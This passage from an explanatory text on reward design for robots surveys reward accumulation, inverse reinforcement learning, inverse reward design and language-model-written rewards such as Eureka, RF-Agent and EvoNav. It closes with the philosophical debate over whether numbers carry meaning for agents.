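The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink, even though the participant's ranking of the states from worst to best seems sensible. Staying earns about 0.3 a step. Going to food nine moves away earns less per step, even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. The agent earns 2.7 on the way and about 10 while it eats, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. Its total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step.

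Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. The driving rewards also neglect this accumulation. A speed reward of 60 and a collision penalty of 100 look reasonable side by side, but when the agent receives the speed reward ten times a second, the speed rewards add up to more than the penalty in under a second.

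Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues studied 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, testing every reward each person had tried with standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm.

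The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at an average of four extra steps without hunger per episode. Some differences were far larger. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while their final choice produced 0.2.

A larger computer experiment supports this result. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate changed the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward led to about 2 to 10 steps without hunger per episode when the discount factor was 0.99, and 43 to 51 when it was 0.8. Chance may have lowered the correlations, because each reward had only ten training runs, but a repeat with 1,000 runs confirmed the difference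 for that one reward.

These results come from one toy task, so the percentages may not carry over to driving, though the mechanism probably does. A team that tunes a collision weight until its current algorithm behaves well has found a weight that suits that algorithm, and a later team that uses the same reward with another algorithm may get different behaviour. Such tuning also makes comparisons unfair, because a rival algorithm has to learn from a reward tuned for its competitor.

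Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in reward design in two cases. A designer can tune a shaping reward this way if it is separate from the task reward. Watching an agent may also reveal that the designer misunderstood what people want, and the task reward should then change to match.

### Do the measurements agree with people?

A team that can't trust its reward usually judges the robot by separate measurements such as speed, distance from people and time taken. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such measurements agree with people's opinions. They recorded a wheeled robot in eight situations, including passing someone in a corridor and crossing a group's path, and ran each situation three times with different tuning. Seventy people watched overhead animations of the 24 runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was,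 and how well it anticipated collisions.

Trepella and colleagues then sorted the runs into two groups by people's ratings, and again by 11 common measurements. They compared the groupings with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Using all 11 measurements, the score was −0.04, so the grouping by measurements matched the grouping by ratings no better than chance.

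Smaller sets did better. The best one reached 0.54, using the robot's average speed, its average distance from the nearest person, the time it spent in people's intimate and personal space, and an estimate of how much it disturbed their movement. But this set was chosen from 2,047 possible combinations using the same 24 runs that produced its score, so it would probably do worse on new runs.

Individually, the distance measurements were related to how friendly and unobtrusive people found the robot. Smoothness was harder to measure. Only the time taken to reach the goal was clearly related to people's ratings, although the total amount of turning should have reflected smoothness. The raters watched dots on a screen and might have felt differently with a robot coming towards them.

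JESSI's designers penalise fast turning to make its path smoother, and report how abruptly its acceleration changes. That measurement wasn't among the 11, so it may match people's impressions better. Until somebody checks, a good score shows only that the robot moves smoothly by that definition, which pedestrians may not share.

### Whether one number is enough

Even with better measurements, the designer would still have to combine them. Knox and colleagues give an example in which even a single outcome is hard to score. A taxi earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second. A bonus for arriving would give the second taxi a higher score, but how large the bonus should be depends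 on the passenger. Stopping short of a pharmacy matters more to someone who urgently needs medicine than to someone who wants a snack.

Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit. Governments put a price on small risks of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life. At that rate, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone costs $11.60. If, for illustration, a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, $11.60 is worth about 35 minutes. A short cut that saves ten minutes would then be acceptable only if it raised the risk of a death by less than about 0.3 in a million.

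Expressing collisions, delay and discomfort in money makes the exchange rates between them visible, so people can argue about them. It doesn't settle who should choose those rates, and some outcomes, such as frightening a pedestrian, have no obvious price. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that had used money as its objective.

Some preferences can't be written as a sum of rewards for single steps, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot passes through two doorways and can keep left or right at each. The building's manager wants it to keep to the same side both times, but doesn't mind which. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the first doorway, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second. The consistent routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the inconsistent routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair has the same combined total, so the consistent routes can't both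 score higher than the inconsistent ones.

The reward at the second doorway doesn't depend on what happened at the first, so it can't penalise switching sides. It could if the state recorded which side the robot had used. A reward that depends only on the current step and state is called a *Markov* reward, and Booth and colleagues note that some measures of performance have no equivalent Markov reward. Abel and colleagues proved a more general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They showed that whether the designer states a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

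Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), worked out when a Markov reward is enough to express a designer's preferences. The preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory and a condition on how they carry over from one time step to the next. Continuity, one of the standard axioms, guarantees that an indifference point exists.

Someone who believes that no amount of time saved could justify any chance of running a person over rejects continuity. No finite collision penalty can express that belief, because with any finite penalty, a small enough chance of a collision would be worth taking to save time. But most people who would say this still drive to work, so their real preferences may be closer to a very large penalty than to an absolute rule.

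### Limits instead of prices

A designer can also take collisions out of the sum and put a limit on them, as path planners do with forbidden cells. For a learning agent, one form of limit applies to the average:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here C(π) is the expected number of collisions per trip under policy π, and d is the most the designer will accept. The designer sets d to a rate, such as one collision in 100,000 trips, and doesn't have to say how many minutes a collision is worth. Many algorithms handle the limit by adjusting a penalty during training, raising it when collisions are too frequent and lowering it when they are rare. Aytemiz and colleagues' method for game characters adjusts the weight on style in a similar way.

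A limit on the average collision rate still permits collisions, and it gives the agent no incentive to stay below the limit if using the whole allowance earns more reward. The limit is also hard to check, because confirming a rate of one collision in 100,000 trips would require simulating at least several hundred thousand trips.

A stricter limit removes dangerous actions before the agent can choose them. Van Der Meer and colleagues do this for walls and other fixed obstacles. At each step, their program uses the latest laser scan to restrict the speeds and turns available to the robot, so that its next position won't overlap anything the laser has detected.

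One study compared a simple neural network with a version that represented actions differently and had a limit meant to prevent collisions with fixed obstacles. In the first set of tests, collisions with obstacles fell from 12.6% of runs to 1.5%, while runs that ended because time ran out rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. Success rose from 86.3% to 92.9%. Because two things changed at once, the limit may not account for all of the improvement. Some collisions with obstacles remained, perhaps because the laser readings contained errors and the program checked only the next position. Collisions with people stayed at 0.2%, as expected, since the limit didn't cover them.

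A limit on an agent's actions must leave it at least one safe action. For a slow indoor robot, that is usually stopping, but on a motorway stopping may be the most dangerous choice. When Knox and colleagues examined a highway-driving reward, they had to compare driving with never setting out, because the cars in that task couldn't safely stop.

Even with limits, an owner choosing between robots needs exchange rates. In the same tests, an older controller called the dynamic window approach had no collisions but ran out of time in 32.1% of runs. The network with restricted actions had 25 more successes and 1.7 more collisions per 100 runs. An owner who thinks one collision outweighs about 15 successful trips should choose the older controller.

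## Deriving costs and rewards from people or language models

Most people could steer a robot along a sensible route, even if they couldn't put numbers on the route's costs. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers a cost or reward function from people's behaviour. A designer can also write a reward and have a program infer what it was probably meant to achieve, or ask a language model to write the reward. With these methods, designers don't have to choose every number, but someone still has to decide what counts as good behaviour.

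### Fitting terrain costs to a demonstrated route

*Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, describes a program that learns terrain costs from an expert's route. The designer supplies a map and a list of terrain types, and the program looks for costs that give the expert's route a lower total cost than every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the expert's route. In a simple version, it is one unit for each cell on the alternative that the expert didn't enter.

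Suppose a robot can reach its goal over six cells of road or four cells of grass, and the expert takes the road. The program starts with a cost of 2 for both terrains, so the road route costs 12 and the grass route 8. One update has four steps:

1. The program temporarily takes 1 off the cost of every cell that isn't on the expert's route, which lowers the grass route to 4. This discount directs the planner to routes that don't yet lose by a large enough margin.
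2. The planner finds the cheapest route, which is the grass.
3. The program counts the terrain on both routes. The expert's has six cells of road, and the planner's has four cells of grass.
4. It lowers the cost of terrain that the expert used more and raises the cost of terrain that the planner used more.

In symbols, the last step is

w ← w − η(f_expert − f_planner)

where w is the list of costs, f counts the cells of each terrain and η sets the size of the change. With η = 0.1, the cost of road falls to 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the cost of grass rises to 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

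The expert's road route now costs 8.4 and the grass route 9.6. The difference is only 1.2, and the margin should be 4. A second update changes the terrain costs to 0.8 for road and 2.8 for grass, which makes the route totals 4.8 and 11.2. The planner then chooses the road even with the discount on grass, so the terrain counts match and the costs stop changing.

The margin rules out the useless solution of setting every terrain's cost to 0, which would tie the expert's route with every other route instead of putting it ahead by 4. The full method also pulls all the costs slightly towards 0, because the program could otherwise widen any existing margin by scaling up every cost. But the costs have to stay positive, or the planner could lower its total by driving back and forth over the same cell.

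Because the costs belong to terrain types, a planner can use them on new maps. Ratliff and colleagues trained their planner on satellite images. Example routes that kept to roads produced different costs for the same kinds of terrain than routes that stayed hidden among trees. The designer still chooses which terrain features the program can use. If an expert avoids grass only when it is wet and the map doesn't record wetness, the program must assign all grass a single compromise cost.

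### When people take different routes

If one driver takes the road and another takes the grass, no set of costs can make each route cheaper than the other. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) handle such disagreements in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by giving every route a probability:

P(route) = e^(−C(route)) / Σ e^(−C(r))

C is a route's total cost, and the sum in the denominator covers all possible routes r. If three routes cost 2, 3 and 4, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

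The program adjusts the costs until the model's routes use each feature, such as motorways or left turns, as much on average as the drivers' routes do. Many probability distributions could match those averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow. This avoids adding assumptions about the drivers, and it leads to the exponential formula.

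The costs now also reflect how consistently people choose. If drivers take the road on 80% of trips in the two-terrain example, the grass route must cost ln 4 (about 1.39) more than the road route. If they took the road on 99% of trips, the difference would be about 4.6.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The program learned from a fifth of the approximately 13,000 usable trips, then predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and destination.

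| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72% | 43% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75% | 47% |
| Maximum entropy | 79% | 53% |

The learned costs predict routes only modestly better than assuming drivers take the fastest one, since taxi drivers usually take a fast route anyway. The test trips also came from the same drivers and city as the training trips. The study therefore supports using the learned costs to predict those drivers' routes, but it is weaker evidence that the costs describe what the drivers care about.

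### What demonstrations leave open

In the two-terrain example, several sets of costs fit drivers who take the road 80% of the time. Road could cost 1 per cell and grass 1.85, or road 2 and grass 3.35. Either way, the grass route costs about 1.39 more. On a new map with a route of nine road cells and another of five grass cells, the first set gives totals of 9 for the road and about 9.2 for the grass, so a planner would choose the road by a small margin. The second set gives 18 and about 16.7, so the planner would choose the grass.

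Collecting more trips on the original map wouldn't help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out that if two rewards lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The simplest example is a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every policy equally good, including the expert's.

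How much the demonstrations leave open depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove results for three common assumptions, all with unlimited data:

| Demonstrator | What the demonstrations settle |
|---|---|
| Always acts optimally, but doesn't show every equally good action | not always even which policies are best |
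| Always acts optimally and shows every equally good action | which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank |
| Makes mistakes, with worse mistakes exponentially rarer | how all policies rank |

A reward of 0 everywhere can be consistent with the first assumption. The second usually rules it out, because a person with no preferences would have shown every possible action.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than a perfect one. Someone who always walks round the puddle shows only that its extra cost, p, is at least 2, so p could be 3 or 300. The difference matters if building work lengthens the detour from 6 moves to 12. The straight route costs 7 when p is 3, which is less than the longer detour, but 304 when p is 300. Now suppose only one detour is open, the original 6-move one, and the person goes through the water one time in ten. Under the exponential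 rule, the straight route must cost ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the detour, so p is about 4.2.

Even unlimited demonstrations of this kind cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward. One is potential-based shaping, which shifts the returns of all policies equally. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if entering the puddle leads to a soaking three times in ten, a penalty of 5 for each soaking has the same average as a penalty of 1.5 for each entry.

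Neither change matters as long as the robot works in the environment where people demonstrated the task. But suppose the robot's casing starts to leak and it gets soaked six times in ten. With the charge for soakings, the straight route costs 4 + 3 = 7 on average, so the robot should take the detour. With the fixed charge, the route still costs 5.5, so the robot should go straight. Demonstrations from before the leak can't show which charge is right.

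The results in the table also require the program's model of the demonstrator to be correct, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic for people. Most methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, although psychologists have found that people often depart from both. A program could try to learn the person's habits and reward together, but from behavior alone it couldn't distinguish someone who always chooses the best route from someone with the opposite preferences who always chooses the worst.

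Demonstrations in several environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. If a person still walks round the puddle when the detour takes 12 moves, p must be at least 8. Earlier studies cited by Skalse and colleagues found less ambiguity when they combined behaviour from several tasks. A designer may not need the exact reward, because the ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour in the robot's actual job.

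### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that a designer writes by hand is also ambiguous. It may work well in the situations the designer had in mind but assign arbitrary values to everything else. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants.

Let w̃ be the written reward, w* the reward the designer really has in mind, and M̃ the environment the designer was thinking about. Their central assumption is

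P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × J*(w̃))

J*(w̃) is the expected return, measured by w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in M̃, and β sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

The last term is the probability that the program gave to w* before it saw the written reward.

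Their main example is a robot that meets lava its designer never considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design-stage map offers a route across six cells of dirt or one across four cells of grass. The designer sets a cost of 1 for each dirt cell and 2 for each grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route, which costs 6 instead of 8. Lava isn't on the map, so it gets the default cost of 1.

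The program considers two possible true costs for grass, 2 and 1, and thinks them equally likely at first. Suppose the designer's only alternative was a reward that sent the robot over the grass, and let β be 1. If grass really costs 2, the dirt route costs 6 and the grass route 8, so the chance of writing the reward that leads to dirt is

e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−8)) ≈ 0.88

If grass really costs 1, the grass route costs 4 and that chance falls to about 0.12. Given the written reward, the program assigns an 88% probability to grass costing 2.

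The program also considers two possible true costs for lava, 1 and 20. Neither route on the design-stage map contains lava, so the written reward is equally likely under either cost. The program therefore keeps the probability of each cost at 50%, even though the designer wrote down a cost of 1.

The robot then encounters a map where it can cross either five cells of lava or nine cells of dirt. A planner that takes the written costs literally compares 5 with 9 and crosses the lava. A cautious planner compares each route's highest plausible cost, which is 100 for the lava and 9 for the dirt, and crosses the dirt. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, robots that planned cautiously entered lava far less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

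The worst-case comparison needs a common reference point. Adding 50 to the cost of every route leaves a designer's preferences unchanged, but it could make one set of possible costs look worse than all the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each route against a reference, such as the behaviour the written reward produced at the design stage.

Caution hurts the robot's performance when the unfamiliar terrain is harmless. If the new cells were gravel instead of lava, the robot would have the same beliefs about them and would cross up to 99 cells of dirt to avoid five of gravel. If gravel surrounded the goal and the robot could stop at a smaller cost, it would never reach the goal. The method is most likely to make a robot too cautious where almost everything is new, such as in a carpeted office when its designer had only considered concrete.

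A planner could use the average cost instead. If each cell of the new terrain costs 20 with probability q and 1 otherwise, the five cells cost 5 × (1 + 19q) on average, so the robot would cross them if q were below about 4%. This makes the robot less likely to avoid gravel but more likely to drive into lava. Designers can also test more kinds of terrain during design or let the robot ask a person. None of this helps if the robot's sensors classify lava as dirt, because the program then treats the lava as known terrain.

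### Language models that write reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the writing of rewards to a language model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, credit Eureka with the first fully automatic version of a loop that several later systems have adopted:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines what the agent observes.
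2. It writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
3. A learning algorithm trains a new agent on each function.
4. A fixed score, which people have written, measures how well each agent does the task.
5. The language model receives the best function, its score and a record of how each of its terms changed during training. It then writes the next batch.

Eureka's loop automates the trial and error people usually use to tune rewards. By default, it tries 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, so it trains 80 agents for one task. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

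*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as finding the reward R that maximises F(𝒜(R)), where 𝒜 is the learning algorithm, which turns a reward into a trained policy, and F is the fixed score. Training directly on F often fails because F gives the agent too little guidance. When a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forward, agents trained on F scored 0.14, compared with 6.75 for agents trained on an expert's reward.

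The language model therefore mostly writes shaping rewards, while F represents the task. These rewards needn't be potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. The loop rejects a harmful reward only if it lowers F.

Because the result is ordinary code, a designer can read it, but the names in it can mislead. One function published by Gao and colleagues contains a term called "smooth_movement_penalty", which penalizes the agent for the distance between its two hands and doesn't measure movement.

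### RF-Agent and the value of a better search

Eureka builds each round on the best function so far, so it can discard a weak reward function that one more change would have fixed. RF-Agent keeps every function in a tree, with each revision attached to the function it came from. When choosing which function to revise next, it favours branches with high scores and branches it has explored little, much as AlphaZero's search does with moves. The language model then revises the function by adding or removing terms, changing weights, borrowing from successful functions, drawing on the history of a branch or trying a different structure.

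Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated control tasks. In seven of them, agents had to run, hover, open a cabinet or turn an object in one hand. They compared it with Eureka and with REvolve, which maintains a population of reward functions and combines them. All three systems could try 80 functions per task. On the scale below, 0 is the result of training on F and 1 is the result of training on an expert's reward:

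| Language model | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

The cabinet task has a very large effect on these averages. The expert's reward scored only 0.11 out of 1 on it and training on F scored 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 with GPT-4o counts as about 10.7 in its average. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent's average with GPT-4o is about 1.34 and Eureka's is about 1.19, a much smaller lead.

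The other ten tasks required two robot hands to work together, for example to stack blocks or open a bottle. Gao and colleagues allowed 512 functions per task and used only GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the experts' rewards on the tasks where those rewards worked well, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the experts' success rate on three of them.

Training the agents accounts for most of the expense. On a server with four graphics cards, RF-Agent averaged 9 hours per task for the first seven tasks and 40 hours per two-handed task. For the ant task, the language model cost about 32 cents.

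A newer language model seems to reduce the advantage of RF-Agent's more elaborate search over Eureka. Liu and colleagues ran both systems again on the same 17 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka averaged 0.664 and RF-Agent 0.651, though RF-Agent's scores may have been lower because it was given 80 attempts instead of 512. On the other seven tasks, RF-Agent averaged 2.63 and Eureka 2.14, but if the cabinet task were excluded, Eureka would lead by about 1.64 to 1.49.

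MLREF, which stores and reuses individual reward terms, averaged 0.708 on the two-handed tasks, counting only the best of three runs per task. When its developers replaced its language model with the older GPT-4o on three tasks, it kept only 41% of its performance on average. Removing any one of the three main parts of its search method reduced performance less.

### Cheaper tests for a robot in a crowd

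*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to a simulated robot that crosses a 12-metre square among up to 20 people. It tests reward functions in three stages to avoid training a full agent for every function.

EvoNav's first stage scores candidate reward functions without any training. It uses 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot trajectories each. Simple rules rank the trajectories by success, then progress, then collisions, and EvoNav ranks them again by the total reward each candidate function would give. The closer a function's ranking is to the rule-based one, the higher the function scores. In the second stage, EvoNav trains small networks for 8,000 steps each, and the language model revises the functions based on the results. EvoNav runs full training, at 10 million steps per agent, only in the third stage.

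Zhao and colleagues compared agents that had the same network and training procedure but different rewards. CARD is another system that uses a language model to write rewards. These results come from tests in which people could change their destinations on the way:

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Hit someone | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
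| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

When people's behaviour was more regular, the gap between EvoNav and the hand-written reward narrowed, with success rates of 95.6% and 94.0%. EvoNav's search took 9.2 hours on a graphics card, compared with 36 for CARD. Most of EvoNav's success rate came from the first two stages, which needed less computation than full training. Success was 90.1% after the first stage and 92.9% after the second. Full training then reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

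EvoNav's robot also intruded more on the places where people were about to walk. Its intrusion score, apparently a percentage of the time, was 7.71, compared with 4.18 for the hand-written reward. An owner who cares about pedestrians' comfort could reasonably prefer the hand-written reward, even though it succeeded less often.

### The measure that picks the winner

Choosing between those two robots requires deciding how much intrusion to accept for a given gain in success, the kind of trade-off that designers hoped to avoid setting themselves. In EvoNav, the language model makes that decision when it ranks the final functions on success, time, path length, intrusion and distance from people. Zhao and colleagues list these measures in their description of the procedure but give no weights for them. Collisions are not listed separately, so hitting someone and running out of time both count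 as failures to reach the goal.

The rules in EvoNav's first stage also put progress ahead of avoiding collisions. If the rules are applied as written, a robot that travels most of the way and then hits someone would rank above one that stops early and hits nobody. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed had the same flaw.

RF-Agent's fixed scores are also incomplete. In one two-handed task, the agent must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. Gao and colleagues list a score of 1 for this task whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. RF-Agent scored 1.000 on the task when Liu and colleagues ran it. If they used the same score, that result shows only that the spout got close enough to the bucket.

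Picking the highest-scoring of 80 or 512 functions also favours those that were lucky in the search. Liu and colleagues found that versions of MLREF with parts removed often selected functions that did well during the search but worse in the final test. A separate test with new random seeds can reveal this kind of luck, but not a mistake in the score itself.

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to put into a formula. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones. A score for forward speed wouldn't reveal the problem. In their system, a model that can interpret video describes what each trained robot does, and the program uses the descriptions to guide the search and select the winner.

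They tested the system on seven tasks, including trotting, cantering and crawling sideways like a crab. On three of the tasks, human judges preferred its results to those of other systems in 51% to 63% of comparisons. A separate panel of video models gave it an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best competitor.

However, the panel's ratings could be badly wrong. It gave 3.94 out of 5 to a competitor's trot that scored 0% on a measure combining balance, speed, smoothness and foot timing. Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that the video models' ratings can't establish correct coordination on their own. Foot measurements were also an incomplete guide. On the crab crawl, their system scored 48% for foot contacts against another system's 65%, but people preferred its crawl to those of the other systems taken together.

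## What the numbers mean to the agent

A person who watches a robot crawl like a crab knows how the crawl should look and notices when it goes wrong, but the robot's learning algorithm has only numbers to work with. Whether this means the robot has no idea what it is doing involves several different questions.

An agent *represents* something if part of its internal state reliably changes with that thing. By this modest definition, even a thermostat represents the temperature. A robot that carries parcels across a wet lobby could represent:

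- its situation, such as the cell it occupies and the position of the puddle
- its objective, such as a total of 1 per move plus a surcharge for the puddle
- why the outcome matters to people, for instance because a soaked parcel may contain somebody's medicine

A planner represents its situation as a cell and its objective as a table of costs. Nothing in the planner depends on what the parcel contains. A trained network may not represent its objective at all, because the training program computes the reward. If engineers delete the reward code after training, the network will still choose the same actions.

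### The crate and the patient

Suppose a warehouse and a hospital have the same layout as the puddle floor. In the warehouse, cell P holds a cardboard crate that the robot would crush, while in the hospital a patient is lying there. Both designers have entered a surcharge of 1 for that cell, so both robots take the straight route, which costs 5, rather than the detour, which costs 6.

The same thing happens in any problem of this kind. Skalse and colleagues write a decision problem as a list of six items, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). These are the states, the actions, the probabilities of each transition, the probabilities of each starting state, the rewards and the discount factor. Now let f give every state a new name and g give every action a new name, while the numbers stay the same:

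τ′(f(s′) | f(s), g(a)) = τ(s′ | s, a)

R′(f(s), g(a), f(s′)) = R(s, a, s′)

If the starting probabilities and γ also match, every run in the first problem corresponds to a run in the second with the same probability and return. A policy's value, J, is the average of those returns, so corresponding policies have the same J. The best policies in the two problems therefore also correspond, whether f turns "crate" into "patient" or into "cell 8".

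The names could affect the robot's choice if two routes tied and the program broke ties alphabetically. But the robot would then be responding to the spelling of "patient", which is unrelated to what a patient is. The example is plausible because Nav2's standard obstacle layer almost certainly gives a person and a wall the same value.

The size of a number also has no meaning on its own, since multiplying all the rewards by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the penalty is 1,000,000 for hitting a patient and 500,000 for each move, the robot will hit the patient to save three moves, even though the first number looks like an expression of horror. Potential-based shaping can even change the rewards unevenly without changing the best policy.

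Scaling the rewards can change the behavior of an agent that sometimes chooses badly. Under the exponential rule that described imperfect demonstrators, an agent picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1. Doubling every reward raises this to 88%. Halving the agent's sensitivity to rewards then brings it back to 73%, so the size of a reward matters only relative to that sensitivity.

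### What relabelling proves

What an object is can affect a planner's choice only through the states, transitions and numbers. If a patient matters more than a crate, someone has to give the patient's cell a higher cost, forbid it, or add a detector and a rule that does one of these.

Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that meaning is absent. A surgeon in a perfect simulator would do what she does with real patients, but that wouldn't show that patients mean nothing to her. To argue that the numbers mean nothing to a planner, we also have to look inside it. An engineer can list everything that a simple planner stores: cells, costs and a queue of places to explore.

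Learned systems are harder to judge because nobody can read a large network's stored contents in the same way. The argument's premise may also fail, because a crate and a patient no longer produce the same input. A camera records different images of them, and a language model receives different words. A network may have learned to respond to those differences even though no designer assigned them a number.

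### Names in the code

Drew McDermott criticized misleading labels in AI programs in his April 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper concentrates on three mistakes made by AI researchers. One is what he called *wishful mnemonics*, which Envisioning's glossary explains as giving parts of a program names such as GOAL or UNDERSTAND without evidence that they do what the names suggest. McDermott's remedy was to call such a routine something like G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything.

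If the name LETHAL_OBSTACLE is removed from Nav2, the program still contains a value that marks cells where a sensor detected something, and planners still won't route through those cells. That justifies the word "obstacle", but nothing in the program supports "lethal". Without its name, the goal KillEnemy in F.E.A.R. is only a desired value for one variable. Samuel's piece-advantage term could keep its name with its sign reversed, although the program would then choose moves that lose its pieces.

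McDermott's argument is the relabelling argument applied to source code, with a more cautious conclusion. He asked for evidence that a program deserved its labels, and left open the possibility that some program could supply it.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

John Searle argued for the stronger conclusion in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, the person matches the shapes against the rules and sends back answers so good that the people outside assume they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. A computer following the same rules would do nothing the person doesn't do, and the person understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

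John Searle later gave a chess version of his Chinese room argument in his 1999 essay *I Married a Computer*. A man who has never learned chess receives symbols that stand for positions, looks them up in a book and hands back other symbols. People outside see good chess moves, but the man doesn't know that he is playing a game.

The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of the machinery, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can reply that a second system running on the memorised rules might understand things the man doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether understanding has to be available to the person following the rules, and the story of the room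 can't be used to settle that.

Searle's argument also doesn't help anyone compare agents. It applies equally to A*, AlphaZero and a language model because all of them run as programs, so no discovery about what goes on inside a network could count against it.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad accepted much of Searle's case but looked for a solution. He compared a system of pure symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more definitions. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the world through the senses, using learned detectors that pick out members of a category. A system could then build other symbols from the basic ones. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes could use the description "striped horse" to recognise a zebra without having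 seen one before.

Searle had already considered putting the room inside a robot. He replied that signals from the robot's camera would reach the man as more symbols, which he would understand no better. Harnad answered that sensing isn't symbol manipulation. The man can carry out a program by shuffling symbols, but he can't do what an eye or a camera does without detecting light.

By Harnad's standard, a robot's costmap is partly grounded. The value 254 appears because a laser beam hit something, so it is connected to solid objects. If the sensor and software can't distinguish people from walls, the value represents only "something solid". Adding a person detector would let the robot represent "person", but not pain, injury or why hitting someone is bad.

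Chess is a strange case for this theory because its symbols have little to connect to. A chess position is an abstract arrangement, and people can play whole games by speaking moves aloud. A program that stores the arrangement correctly arguably has the actual position, not a stand-in for it. It lacks everything that surrounds the game, such as the prize money or the embarrassment of losing.

### Dennett's chess computer

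Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to argue that people are often right to treat machines as having beliefs and goals. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what such a computer will do. A player taking the *physical stance* predicts from the electrical states of the computer's parts, and one taking the *design stance* predicts from knowledge of how the program works. Neither is practical during a game against a strong program, and an opponent who relies on them will usually lose. A player taking the *intentional stance* assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then works out its best move.

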